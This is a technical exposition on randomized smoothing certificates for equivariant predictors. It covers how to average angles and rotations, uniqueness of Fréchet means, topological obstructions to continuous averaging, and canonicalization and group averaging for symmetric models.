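Suppose a model predicts the angle of an object in an image and returns 179° on one noisy copy and −179° on another. The two predictions are only 2° apart, but their ordinary mean is 0°, almost opposite to both. If the model is equivariant and we rotate the image by 90°, the predictions become −91° and −89°. Their mean is −90°, whereas an equivariant smoothing scheme would have moved the original answer from 0° to 90°. This happens because angles are written as numbers between −180° and 180°, so two angles close together on either side of 180° get very different numbers. The ordinary median, taken as the midpoint when a range of values qualifies, fails in the same way.

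Rotations in space have a similar problem. They correspond to the 3 × 3 matrices R with RᵀR = I and determinant 1, where I is the identity matrix. The average of two rotation matrices is usually not a rotation matrix. For example, averaging the rotations by 60° and −60° about the same axis gives a matrix that halves all lengths perpendicular to the axis.

### Certifying an angle as an ordinary number

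Zhang and Frank certify the mean of a numerical output using more information than its range. Their simplest bound needs only the variance C of the base model's outputs on noisy copies of x. Let r(z) be the density of the noise around x′ divided by the density of the noise around x. The mean moves from x to x′ by the average of

(h(z) − f(x))(r(z) − 1)

over the noisy copies z of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C times the standard deviation of r(z), which is √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1) at distance ε. The mean therefore moves by at most ε₂ within the radius

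σ√(ln(1 + ε₂²/C)).

The gradient of the smoothed prediction improves the bound. If it has length G, the part of the output that varies linearly with the noise accounts for at least σ²G² of the variance, and it moves the mean by at most εG. Only the rest of the variance can be arranged in the worst possible way, so the total movement is at most

εG + √(C − σ²G²) √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

For σ = 0.75 and ε = 0.21, the last factor is 0.056, compared with 0.286 in the bound that uses only the variance. The tightest version also uses the mean and range of the outputs, and one has to compute it numerically.

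Zhang and Frank tested their method on 100 images of rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, ten for each digit, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. A prediction counted as stable if it moved by at most 10°. They compared the method with α-smoothing, which averages the outputs after discarding the most extreme ones. With the best noise level for each method, the mean certified radius was 0.210 for theirs and 0.120 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on six images. Without the gradient, their method reached only 0.090.

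The results are not fully comparable because the probability of 0.9 used for both methods means different things. For α-smoothing it is the target probability that the prediction stays within the tolerance, while for the new method it is the statistical confidence in the measured quantities. Zhang and Frank also acknowledge that their confidence limits are approximations for large samples.

The network had convolutional layers equivariant under rotations by multiples of 45°, followed by a layer that predicted the cosine and sine of the angle. Zhang and Frank describe the final convolutional features as invariant. Completely invariant features would be the same for an image and its rotated copy, so the last layer couldn't predict the angle from them. It must also use the features' positions, and nothing in the description guarantees that the predicted angle changes by exactly the image's rotation.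 The average error was 4.53°.

Zhang and Frank say that their certificate treats the angle as a bounded number and does not use its periodicity. To check that the improvement did not depend on angles, they also certified a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years. On 100 images, the mean certified radius was 2.152, compared with 1.651 without the gradient and 0.817 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the images. All three methods did best by this measure at the largest noise level, σ = 0.75, on color values between 0 and 1. But more noise made the smoothed age estimates less accurate, and Zhang and Frank chose the noise level by radius alone.

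### The cost of the cut

Treating angles as ordinary numbers makes the certificate depend on the image's orientation. Suppose half of the noisy copies give 89° and half give 91°. The variance is 1, so the variance bound certifies a tolerance of 10° up to a radius of 2.15σ. Rotating the image by another 90° changes the outputs to 179° and −179°, which raises the variance to 32,041 and reduces the radius to 0.056σ. The prediction also changes from 90°, which was correct, to 0°, which is wrong by 180°.

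The radius is small partly because the smoothed mean can be very sensitive to the input. If the model chooses between 179° and −179° according to which side of a plane the noisy copy falls on, a shift of 0.07σ moves the mean by 10°. The smoothed predictor is not equivariant, so Proposition 2 cannot extend a certificate for one orientation to the others.

An average over many images can hide this problem. If the outputs for each image spread over an arc of 20°, only about one in 18 randomly rotated images has outputs on both sides of the cut.

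The problem also affects how Zhang and Frank checked their certificates. They searched for perturbations that move the prediction by more than 10° and found them at 3.4 times the certified radius on average. But the search averaged cosines and sines, which correctly places the mean of 175° and −175° at 180°, while the certificate covers the ordinary mean. For two images, the search found such a perturbation inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, but the mismatch between the two means could also explain it, because the direction of the average vector can change quickly when the outputs are widely spread.

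### Averages, medians and centers on the circle

Averaging cosines and sines is an equivariant way to smooth angles. It treats each angle as a unit vector, averages the vectors, and returns the direction of the result. Rotating all the vectors by the same angle rotates their average by that angle, so the scheme is equivariant whenever the average isn't zero. For rotations in space, one can average the matrices and take the nearest rotation matrix, if it is unique.

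This scheme also has a certificate. The earlier bound for vectors of limited length implies that the average arrow moves by at most m = 2(2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1). If its length L is greater than m, its direction changes by at most arcsin(m/L).

Another option is Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing with the circular distance, the length of the shorter arc between two angles. The method returns the midpoint of the shortest arc that contains half of the outputs. Rotations and reflections preserve this distance, so Schuchardt and colleagues' result for isometries implies that the method is equivariant as long as the center is unique.

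The better choice depends on how far the outputs spread. For normally distributed outputs and exact probabilities, the two bounds are as follows.

| Standard deviation of outputs | ε | Bound for average arrow | Bound for center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.1σ | 4.6° | 3.0° |
| 2° | 0.5σ | 23° | 4.1° |
| 10° | 0.1σ | 4.6° | 15° |
| 10° | 0.5σ | 24° | 20° |

The bound for the average arrow shrinks to zero with ε but hardly gets tighter when the outputs are closely clustered. The bound for the center gets much tighter when they are closely clustered but does not shrink to zero with ε. Neither bound depends on where the outputs lie relative to 180°.

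In three dimensions, the natural distance between two rotations is the angle of the rotation that carries one onto the other. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) uses this angle to measure errors in a drone's estimated orientation. Turning the camera multiplies every predicted rotation matrix on one side, choosing new axes for the object multiplies it on the other, and neither changes the distance. Center smoothing with a sampled center needs only these pairwise angles and gives the usual bound 3R̂. *CLOSURE* (2024) computes the smallest ball around a set of rotations by repeatedly moving its center toward the farthest rotation. That ball contains the whole set, so center smoothing would still need to find the half of the outputs that fits in the smallest ball.

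The intrinsic median is the point with the smallest mean circular distance to the outputs. The bound 2pR/(2p − 1) from the section on center smoothing applies to it, because that derivation holds for any distance. If all outputs lie within a half-circle, one can unroll the half-circle into a line segment and take the ordinary median.

The Fréchet mean minimizes the mean squared distance to the data points. For ordinary numbers, it is the usual mean. On the circle, it generally differs from the direction of the average arrow. For the angles 0°, 0° and 90°, the Fréchet mean is 30°, while the average arrow points to 26.6°. Means like the average arrow depend on how the circle is placed in a larger space, which *A Lower Bound for Estimating Fréchet Means* (2024) describes as a conceptual drawback.

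Hotz and Huckemann (2011), in *Intrinsic Means on the Circle*, give a simple way to compute the Fréchet mean of n angles. When the circle is cut opposite the Fréchet mean and unrolled, the Fréchet mean must be the ordinary mean of the unrolled angles. Moving the cut past one angle changes that angle by 360° and the ordinary mean by 360°/n, so the candidates for the Fréchet mean are the corners of a regular n-sided polygon. One of these corners is the ordinary mean of the original angles.

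For example, the angles 170°, −170° and −150° have an ordinary mean of −50°, so the candidates for the Fréchet mean are −50°, 70° and −170°. At −170°, the distances to the three angles are 20°, 0° and 20°, with a mean square of 267. At each of the other two candidates, the distances are 100°, 120° and 140° in some order, with a mean square of 14,667, so the Fréchet mean is −170°.

### When the Fréchet mean is unique

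A theorem that Afsari published in 2011 gives a general condition. As *Statistical models and probabilistic methods on Riemannian manifolds* (2021) states it, a distribution has a unique Fréchet mean if it lies inside a ball of radius less than

½ min(π/c, i),

where c² is an upper bound on the curvature of the space. The number i is its injectivity radius: up to this distance from any point, shortest paths from that point are unique. On the circle, i is 180° and the curvature is zero, so the outputs must fit into an open half-circle, meaning one without its endpoints. Rotations in space have i = 180° and c = 1/2, with distance measured by the angle in radians. A ball of radius less than 90° is therefore enough for them too.

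A similar result holds for the median, but *Convergence Analysis of Gradient Algorithms on Riemannian Manifolds Without Curvature Constraints* (2019) also requires that the points do not all lie on one shortest path. Points in a half-circle always lie on one, so the intrinsic median can have the same ties as an ordinary median. Choosing the midpoint breaks these ties symmetrically.

Noise can occasionally push a model's output anywhere on the circle, so the outputs may not all lie within a half-circle. Hotz and Huckemann show that whether the Fréchet mean is unique depends on the outputs near the point opposite it. The point opposite a Fréchet mean can never have positive probability, and if the distribution has a continuous density there, that density cannot exceed the density of the uniform distribution. A distribution with a single peak has a unique Fréchet mean even if it covers the entire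 circle.

A minority of outputs can cause a tie, as in this example based on theirs. Suppose 80% of the outputs equal 0° and the other 20% are spread evenly over an arc centered at 180°.

- If the arc is wider than 72°, the Fréchet mean is 0°.
- If it is exactly 72° wide, every angle from −36° to 36° is a Fréchet mean.
- If it is narrower, there are two Fréchet means, −36° and 36°.

In the last case, the mean would be near 36° for about half of all large samples and near −36° for the rest. Center smoothing, the intrinsic median and the average arrow return 0° in all three cases.

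Even when the mean is unique, it is harder to estimate if some outputs fall near the point opposite it. If the density at that point is half that of the uniform distribution, the standard error of the sample mean doubles under Hotz and Huckemann's formula, so one needs four times as many noisy copies for the same precision.

### Outputs with no preferred direction

If the outputs are uniformly distributed on the circle, every rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, but no angle stays the same under every rotation, so by the stabilizer criterion no equivariant scheme can return an angle for this distribution. Symmetry under a half turn is enough to cause this problem, as in Davies and Gather's example of opposite directions. A uniformly gray square image produces a distribution with this symmetry if the noise and the base model are equivariant under quarter turns.

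### No continuous averaging rule

Even without requiring equivariance, no continuous rule on the circle can combine n ≥ 2 angles into one, ignore their order, and return x when all of them equal x. Macías-Virgós et al. trace the question to Georg Aumann, who studied such rules as "topological n-means". Beno Eckmann proved the impossibility in 1954, and Graciela Chichilnisky later found it independently while studying how societies combine preferences.

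Chèze (2016), in *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox*, proves related results by counting how often the output travels around the circle. The same method gives a short proof here:

1. Move one of the n angles once around the circle and hold the others fixed. If the rule is continuous, its output returns to where it started after some whole number d of turns.
2. The order of the angles doesn't matter, so d is the same for each of them. Moving them around one after another gives nd turns.
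3. One can gradually change this motion into one where all the angles start at the same point and travel together. The number of turns cannot change along the way, because it is a whole number and varies continuously.
4. When all the angles travel together, the output equals their common value and makes one turn. So nd = 1, which is impossible for n ≥ 2.

Such a rule fails for the midpoint of the shorter arc between two nearly opposite angles. The midpoint is 89.5° for 0° and 179°, but −89.5° for 0° and −179°, even though 179° and −179° are only 2° apart.

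Whether such rules exist depends on the shape of the output space. A space is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. A half-circle is contractible, but the circle and the space of rotations are not. *On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) shows that if a connected space has the shape of a finite complex (a space built from finitely many simple pieces) and has a continuous rule for even one fixed n ≥ 2, then it is contractible. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for continuous majority rules, which return any value that more than half of the inputs share. Center smoothing and the intrinsic median also return any such majority value, so neither can be continuous everywhere on the circle.

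A better smoothing scheme cannot remove the jumps from the predictor itself. Suppose a predictor gives the correct angle for every rotated copy of an image of a 7, and each copy gradually fades to the same uniform gray. These images form a disk with the gray image at its center, which we can divide into tiny triangles. Going around each triangle, we add up the shortest turns from each corner's prediction to the next, which gives a multiple of 360°. When we add the totals of all the triangles, the inner edges cancel and the outer edge contributes 360°. At least one triangle therefore has a nonzero total, so the predictions at two of its corners must differ by at least 120°.

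Since the triangles can be arbitrarily small, some almost identical images get predictions at least 120° apart. No valid certificate can guarantee a smaller gap for those images, whatever the noise or smoothing scheme. The predictor can only abstain or give up on some of the rotated copies.

Rankings can have the same problem. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, considers rankings that may contain ties. For three items, excluding the ranking that ties all three, there are 12 such rankings, and they form a circle in which neighbors differ by a single tie. Fang proves that no rule for combining these rankings can ignore the order of the ballots, respect unanimity, and never add or reverse a strict preference in response to new ties in the ballots. If the complete tie is allowed, a rule can meet all three conditions by returning the most detailed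 ranking obtainable from every ballot by adding ties.

A similar solution works for angles. If the predictor returns the average arrow instead of only its direction, its outputs fill a disk, which is contractible. This rule is continuous and equivariant for every output distribution. When the outputs have no preferred direction, the average arrow has length zero, which corresponds to the complete tie.

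### How much concentration is enough

If the result must be an angle, both obstructions disappear when all outputs lie in an open half-circle. The Fréchet mean is then unique, so it rotates with the outputs and changes continuously as they move, provided they still meet this condition. The impossibility proof no longer applies because it requires moving one angle around the circle while holding the others fixed, which would violate the condition. For rotations in space, the corresponding condition is that all outputs lie in a ball of radius less than 90°.

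The average arrow needs less. Suppose a share p of the outputs lies within an angle r < 90° of some direction. Along that direction, these outputs contribute at least p cos r to the average arrow, and the others subtract at most 1 − p. The arrow cannot vanish if

p cos r > 1 − p.

For p = 0.75, this allows any r up to about 70°. The Gaussian bound implies that if 90% of the outputs at x lie within 70° of some direction, at least 78% lie within 70° of the same direction at every input within σ/2 of x. Since 0.78 × cos 70° ≈ 0.27 is greater than 0.22, the average arrow has a well-defined direction at all of these inputs, wherever the remaining outputs lie on the circle.

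### Certified poses

The pose of an object is its rotation and position relative to the camera. Recent work on certified pose estimation from images has mostly verified networks directly instead of smoothing them. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, study a system that finds 23 known points of a parked airplane in an image and then solves for the pose that best explains their positions. They work out how far each point may move before the pose error becomes too large, then verify that the network stays within these limits for every blend of a given image with chosen altered versions, such as a brighter or blurred one.

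This avoids averaging rotations, because the network's outputs are positions in a flat image. But separate limits for each point can be needlessly strict, since errors at different points may partly cancel in the pose. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore verify all the points together. They use an optimization solver to search for an output that violates a joint limit on the errors. The network is certified if none exists. Finding one is inconclusive, because the search covers more outputs than the network can produce. They report that the joint method works at strict error limits where separate checks fail.

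Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It uses the errors on a set of labeled examples to build a region that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, on average over similar new inputs. It doesn't bound how far an attacker can move the prediction for a particular image, but it also depends on the choice of distance. In experiments on a sphere, *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds* (2026) found that regions built from ordinary coordinates needed 26% more area than regions based on distances along the surface. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) found only a 15% to 26% overlap between the hardest quarter of video frames under Euclidean distance and the hardest quarter under a distance that measures rotations by their angle.

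## Certifying more with a known symmetry, and adding a missing one

The Gaussian bound covers every base model that gives an event the probability p, including models whose answer changes when the input rotates. Knowing that the base model is invariant rules those models out and may make it possible to certify more. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, were the first to use invariance this way. They derived two kinds of certificate for point cloud classifiers.

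The orbit-based certificate starts from an ordinary certified ball and adds every transformed copy of every input in it, because an invariant classifier must give all of these the same label. This is Proposition 2 for class labels, and it works with any ordinary certificate.

The tight certificate returns to the proof of the Gaussian bound, in which an opponent picks the worst base model with probability p at x. The opponent now has to pick an invariant model. An invariant model gives the same answer on a whole orbit, so only the orbit of a noisy copy matters. The opponent's best plan is to let the event happen on the orbits for which the ratio of the orbit's density at x′ to its density at x is smallest. For a noisy cloud Z, this ratio is proportional to β(Z, X′)/β(Z, X), where

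β(Z, X) = ∫ exp(⟨g•Z, X⟩/σ²) dg.

The integral runs over the group, and ⟨g•Z, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates.

### Translations

Suppose an attacker moves each of the N points in a cloud by the corresponding row of a table Δ. Let Δ₀ be Δ with the average displacement subtracted from every row, which removes any shift common to all the points.

The orbit-based certificate can cancel any common shift. The best choice cancels the average displacement, so the label is safe if

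‖Δ₀‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For the tight certificate, we can represent each orbit by the cloud centered at the origin. Centering removes the common part of the noise and leaves isotropic Gaussian noise with the same σ in the remaining dimensions. The centered versions of the original and the perturbed cloud differ by Δ₀. The half-space argument therefore applies in this smaller space, and the probability at the perturbed cloud is at least

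Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ₀‖/σ).

This stays above 1/2 under exactly the same condition as before, so for translations the orbit-based certificate is already the best possible from p alone. For two points on a line, the certified disc becomes an infinite strip. Moving one point by 1 gives Δ = (1, 0) and Δ₀ = (0.5, −0.5), and Δ₀ has length 0.71.

### Rotations

For rotations, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the tight certificate is strictly stronger unless the perturbed cloud is a rotated copy of the original. For example, if the input is a single point at the origin of the plane, a rotation-invariant model can use only the noisy copy's distance from the origin, so the worst-case region for the predicted class is a disc instead of a half-plane. For p = 0.8, the disc has radius 1.79σ and holds more than half of the probability until the input has moved by 1.46σ, compared with 0.84σ for the half-plane.

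Their calculations for clouds show the same gap. They set σ = 0.5 and let the attacker enlarge a cloud of norm 0.01. At p = 0.8, the ordinary certificate covers changes of up to about 0.4, and the tight one up to 0.73. Enlarging a cloud involves no rotation, so the orbit-based certificate gives no improvement here.

The advantage fades as the cloud grows relative to the noise, because a small piece of the edge of a large disc is almost straight. Real clouds are large relative to the noise. Their average norm was 10.67 for handwritten digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40 objects, and the classifiers remained accurate only when σ was far below these values.

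In one experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann perturbed clouds by a distance of 0.1 and then rotated them by up to 10°, using σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate covered almost none of the results at 2°, since turning a typical digit by 2° moves it by about 0.37, and 10,000 runs can certify at most 0.32 at this noise level. The orbit-based certificate covered nearly the same share at every angle. The tight certificate did not certify any additional samples. It adds little computation in two dimensions, where 100,000 samples for one of its confidence limits took 0.59 seconds, but the orbit-based certificate is simpler and seems good enough in practice.

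### Why structured outputs are harder

Nobody appears to have derived an equally tight certificate for equivariant structured outputs. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) considers only the margin between the scores of two classes, which is the same for all transformed copies of an input. Schuchardt and Günnemann leave open even the tight certificates for permutations and reflections of point clouds.

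An event such as "the predicted force lies within R of f(x)" can hold for a noisy copy z and fail for g•z, because the force rotates with the molecule. The opponent therefore chooses an output for one member of each orbit, instead of a single yes or no for the whole orbit. That output fixes the outputs for all the other members, and each choice makes the event true on a different part of the orbit.

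For some events, knowing that a model is equivariant cannot improve the certificate. Suppose inputs and outputs are both tables of N points, and the group transforms them in the same way. The model that returns its input unchanged is then equivariant. For this model, the event that one output coordinate lies below some value is a half-space of inputs, which is exactly the worst case of the Gaussian bound. The certificate for the elementwise median uses only events of this type, so equivariance cannot improve its general formula. Center smoothing uses balls instead, and a better bound may exist for those.

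Some of the gain carries over to forces. Translating a molecule leaves its forces unchanged, so every event defined by the forces is invariant under translations, and the bound with ‖Δ₀‖ also applies to center smoothing.

### Base models without the symmetry

All of this requires a symmetric base model. Many vision transformers have no built-in rotation symmetry, and models designed to have it can lose some of it in practice. *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector that is equivariant under quarter turns in exact arithmetic, as long as certain ties do not occur. In its code, rounding and interpolation introduce small errors, and the proof does not cover the final step, which removes duplicate boxes.

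Training on rotated examples is the usual remedy for a missing rotation symmetry, but it does not make the symmetry exact. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) tested models that estimate a person's 3D pose from the 2D positions of their joints in an image. Rotating the image plane made the models much less accurate. Training on rotated examples largely restored their accuracy, but only equivariant methods such as canonicalization removed the equivariance error.

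### Canonicalization

Canonicalization turns each input to a standard pose, runs the model, and turns the output back. Let κ(z) be the group element that takes the standard pose to z, chosen so that κ(g•z) = gκ(z). The new model is

h′(z) = κ(z)•h(κ(z)⁻¹•z).

Replacing z with g•z doesn't change the standard input that the model h receives, but it applies g to the output of h′. So h′ is equivariant for any h.

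If we use h′ as the base model, every noisy copy gets its own pose. The certificate remains valid because the Gaussian bound holds for any base model. By Proposition 3, the smoothed predictor is equivariant if the noise and the smoothing scheme are. Schuchardt and Günnemann's classifiers use this approach. They center each noisy cloud, align it with its principal axes (the directions in which its points spread out most), and average the class scores over the few poses that the axes allow.

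The drawback is that noise also disturbs the estimated pose. *SAVLA* (2026), which puts a canonicalizer in front of a large pretrained robot-control model, points out that errors in this estimate pass directly into the prediction. In a smoothed predictor, such errors scatter the outputs and weaken the certificate, but they cannot invalidate it.

It is tempting to save work by computing the pose only once, from the input itself, and smoothing afterward:

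F(x) = κ(x)•f(κ(x)⁻¹•x).

This predictor is also equivariant, but it can lose the certificate. Suppose the standard pose of a cloud in the plane puts its first point on the positive horizontal axis. The cloud with points (0.01, 0) and (1, 0) is already in this pose. If we move the first point by 0.02, to (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates the cloud by 180° and the second point lands at (−1, 0). The two standard inputs are 2 apart, so a certificate for f at the first input with a radius below 2 does not cover the second.

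### Why the pose has to jump

A better rule does not solve this problem, because Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous canonicalization exists for reorderings of two or more points in two or more dimensions. The same is true of rotations in d ≥ 2 dimensions if the cloud has at least d points.

Two points at the ends of a stick show why a canonicalization for reorderings can't always be continuous. It lists the points in an order that depends only on their positions. Suppose the stick turns slowly by 180° about its middle. If the list changes continuously, its first entry must follow the same end of the stick and finish where the other end began. But the two points now occupy the original positions, so the list should be the original one, with its first entry back where it started.

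Some simpler groups allow a canonicalization that preserves certificates. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, call a canonicalization isometric if the distance between any two standard inputs equals the action-induced distance between the originals. Centering a cloud is isometric for translations, and sorting is isometric for reorderings of a list of single numbers. The action-induced distance never exceeds the ordinary one, so a perturbation of size ε moves the standard input by at most ε. An invariant predictor wrapped in such a canonicalization therefore keeps its certificate.

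This is not enough for equivariant outputs, because F also has to undo the pose. Suppose the input is the list (1.00, 1.01) and f assigns 0 to the smaller number and 5 to the larger, so the prediction is (0, 5). If the input changes to (1.01, 1.00), the sorted list stays the same, but the prediction becomes (5, 0).

*LexiCan* (2026) proposes a canonicalization for point clouds and proves that near almost every cloud, small changes to the cloud cause only proportionally small changes to its standard form. The exceptions have zero volume. A certificate would also need a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest cloud where the standard form jumps, because a certified ball can contain an exception even if its center is not one.

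For a small group, a smoothed classifier can tolerate the jumps. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) chooses the transformation that maximizes the network's output. We can do the same after smoothing and score each class by its largest probability over all transformed copies of the input. The Gaussian bound holds for each copy, so it holds for the maximum too. If the best class has score s and the second best has score t, the label stays the same for every ε below

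(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(t)),

even if the chosen transformation changes. With quarter turns, this takes four times as many runs.

### Frames

Frame averaging replaces the single pose with a small set of poses and averages the results. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) explains that the set F(x) may depend on the input but must satisfy F(g•x) = gF(x). Because the set is finite, the method also works for groups such as translations, where uniform averaging over the whole group is impossible.

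Frames can still jump between nearby inputs. Dym and colleagues prove that, for reorderings of n points in two or more dimensions, the only frame that keeps every continuous model continuous is the whole group, which has n! elements. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no frame of bounded size preserves continuity in this way. They solve this by giving the poses unequal weights. In the plane, each point can define a pose by its direction from the origin, with a weight that drops to zero as the point approaches the origin, where its direction becomes ambiguous.

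One experiment compared several methods on handwritten digits, each turned into a cloud of 100 points in random order. A simple network recognized 25.5% of the digits without symmetrization and 85.6% when the points were sorted from left to right. Weighted frames reached 88.7% with 25 sampled orders per digit. These frames are a natural choice inside a base model, but a smoothed predictor wrapped in them would still lack a certificate, because continuity alone doesn't limit how fast a prediction changes.

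### Random group averaging

Random group averaging needs no pose. It applies the method described earlier for denoisers to the whole base model. For each noisy copy z of x, it draws a uniformly random group element g and uses the output g⁻¹•h(g•z). The smoothing scheme then combines these outputs as usual. Cornish (2024), in *Neural Network Symmetrisation in Concrete Settings*, describes a general form of this method and notes that averaging the outputs directly may be impossible if they do not form a convex space. Rotations are an example. *SymDiff* (2024) applies the idea to diffusion models.

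Assume that the group is compact, as finite groups and groups of rotations are, that it acts on the inputs by isometries, and that the noise is isotropic Gaussian. A compact group has a uniform distribution that does not change if we multiply every element by a fixed k. Let ν̃(x) be the distribution of g⁻¹•h(g•z), where g is drawn from this uniform distribution and z is a noisy copy of x. Then ν̃ is equivariant for any base model h, meaning that ν̃(k•x) = k•ν̃(x). Because k is an isometry, noisy copies of k•x have the same distribution as k•z. As with the denoiser, replacing z with k•z transforms the distribution of the output by k, since gk has the same uniform distribution as g.

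Any equivariant smoothing scheme now gives an equivariant smoothed predictor, even if h has no symmetry. The certificate stays the same because the probability over g that the output for z falls in a set S is between 0 and 1, and the Gaussian bound holds for averages of such probabilities. Each run draws its own g, so the method needs no extra runs.

There is no uniform distribution over translations, so Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) handle them separately in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*. They subtract the center of the points from the input and add it back to the output.

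The proof also doesn't cover rotations that require interpolation. A new pixel halfway between four old ones averages four independent noise values, which halves the noise's standard deviation. Rotating a noisy image by 45° therefore leaves smoother noise than adding noise after the rotation. The certificate for the given orientation is still valid, but the predictor is only approximately equivariant.

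### The cost of poor alignment

The new output distribution is a mixture over g of the model's output distributions at g•x, each mapped back by the inverse of g. If the base model is nearly equivariant, these distributions almost coincide and the certificate hardly changes. Otherwise, they can be far apart.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label to 99% of the noisy copies of an upright image, but to only 60% when the image is rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. Averaging over the four orientations gives about 70%, so the certified radius falls from 2.33σ to 0.52σ.

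The effect can be worse for vectors. If a model predicts the force (1, 0) however the molecule is oriented in the plane, turning the outputs back spreads them evenly over a circle of radius 1. The smallest ball that holds half of them is centered at the origin and also has radius 1. Center smoothing therefore predicts zero force for every input, but its bound on how far the prediction can move, 2R, is still 2.

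Kim and colleagues reduce the spread by learning which transformations to draw. A small equivariant network looks at the input and produces a random pose, and the distribution of poses must transform with the input. Group averaging, frame averaging and canonicalization are all special cases. The proof above extends to this method if the network sees each noisy copy, since a pose for k•z then has the same distribution as k times a pose for z. They compared the approaches without smoothing:

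| Task | Group averaging | Canonicalization | Frame averaging | Learned poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting graphs into two classes (accuracy) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a pattern in graphs of 44 to 188 nodes (accuracy) | 84.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Predicting the positions of five particles (squared error) | 0.00414 | 0.00508 | not tested | 0.00401 |

Group averaging did well with five particles, which can be ordered in only 120 ways, but did no better than guessing on the first task, where graphs had up to 64 nodes. In the second task, all four methods used a vision transformer pretrained on photographs.

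### How many transformations are enough

Averaging over a fixed set of rotations leaves an equivariance error. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found an error of about 0.01 even with all 60 rotations of an icosahedron. Canonicalization by principal axes needed only one run of the model and matched an exactly equivariant network on typical inputs.

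*Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) studies the same question for language models whose answers depend on irrelevant details, such as the numbering of a graph's nodes. It proves that sampling more answers for one numbering cannot replace renumbering, because two models can agree on that numbering and still differ in their average over all numberings. Similarly, in smoothing, more noisy copies of x reveal little about a model's behavior near g•x when it is far from x.

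They also show that one random set of m transformations approximates the full average for every model at once. With probability 1 − δ, the root mean square error is at most

(8/3)√(ln(|G|/δ)/m)

times the model's original variation over the group. A graph with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ numberings. Reducing the variation to a tenth with δ = 0.01 takes about 33,000 of them by this formula. The logarithm is the price of using the same set for every model. Smoothing with a fresh g for each noisy copy avoids it, because a confidence limit for the probability of one event depends on the number of runs and not on the size of the group.

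### Certifying an almost equivariant model

If the base model is nearly equivariant, one can also leave it unchanged and certify the remaining equivariance error. Schuchardt and colleagues give no method for this, but Kumar and Goldstein's argument about overlapping balls yields a method for small groups. Let the group act by isometries on inputs and outputs, and let f be the base model h after center smoothing with isotropic Gaussian noise.

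1. For each noisy copy z of x, compute g⁻¹•h(g•z) for every g in the group.
2. Find a radius R such that, with a probability above Φ(ε/σ), all of these outputs lie within R of f(x).
3. By the Gaussian bound, the same event has a probability above 1/2 at every x′ within distance ε of x.
4. For each g, the ball of radius R around f(x) therefore holds more than half of the outputs at g•x′ after we undo g. As in the certificate for center smoothing, it follows that

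d(f(x), g⁻¹•f(g•x′)) ≤ 2R.

The prediction is equivariant-robust even though neither h nor f is exactly equivariant. With quarter turns, the certificate takes four runs per noisy copy. Unlike random group averaging, this method must check every group element for each copy, so it is impractical for large groups such as the renumberings of a graph's nodes.
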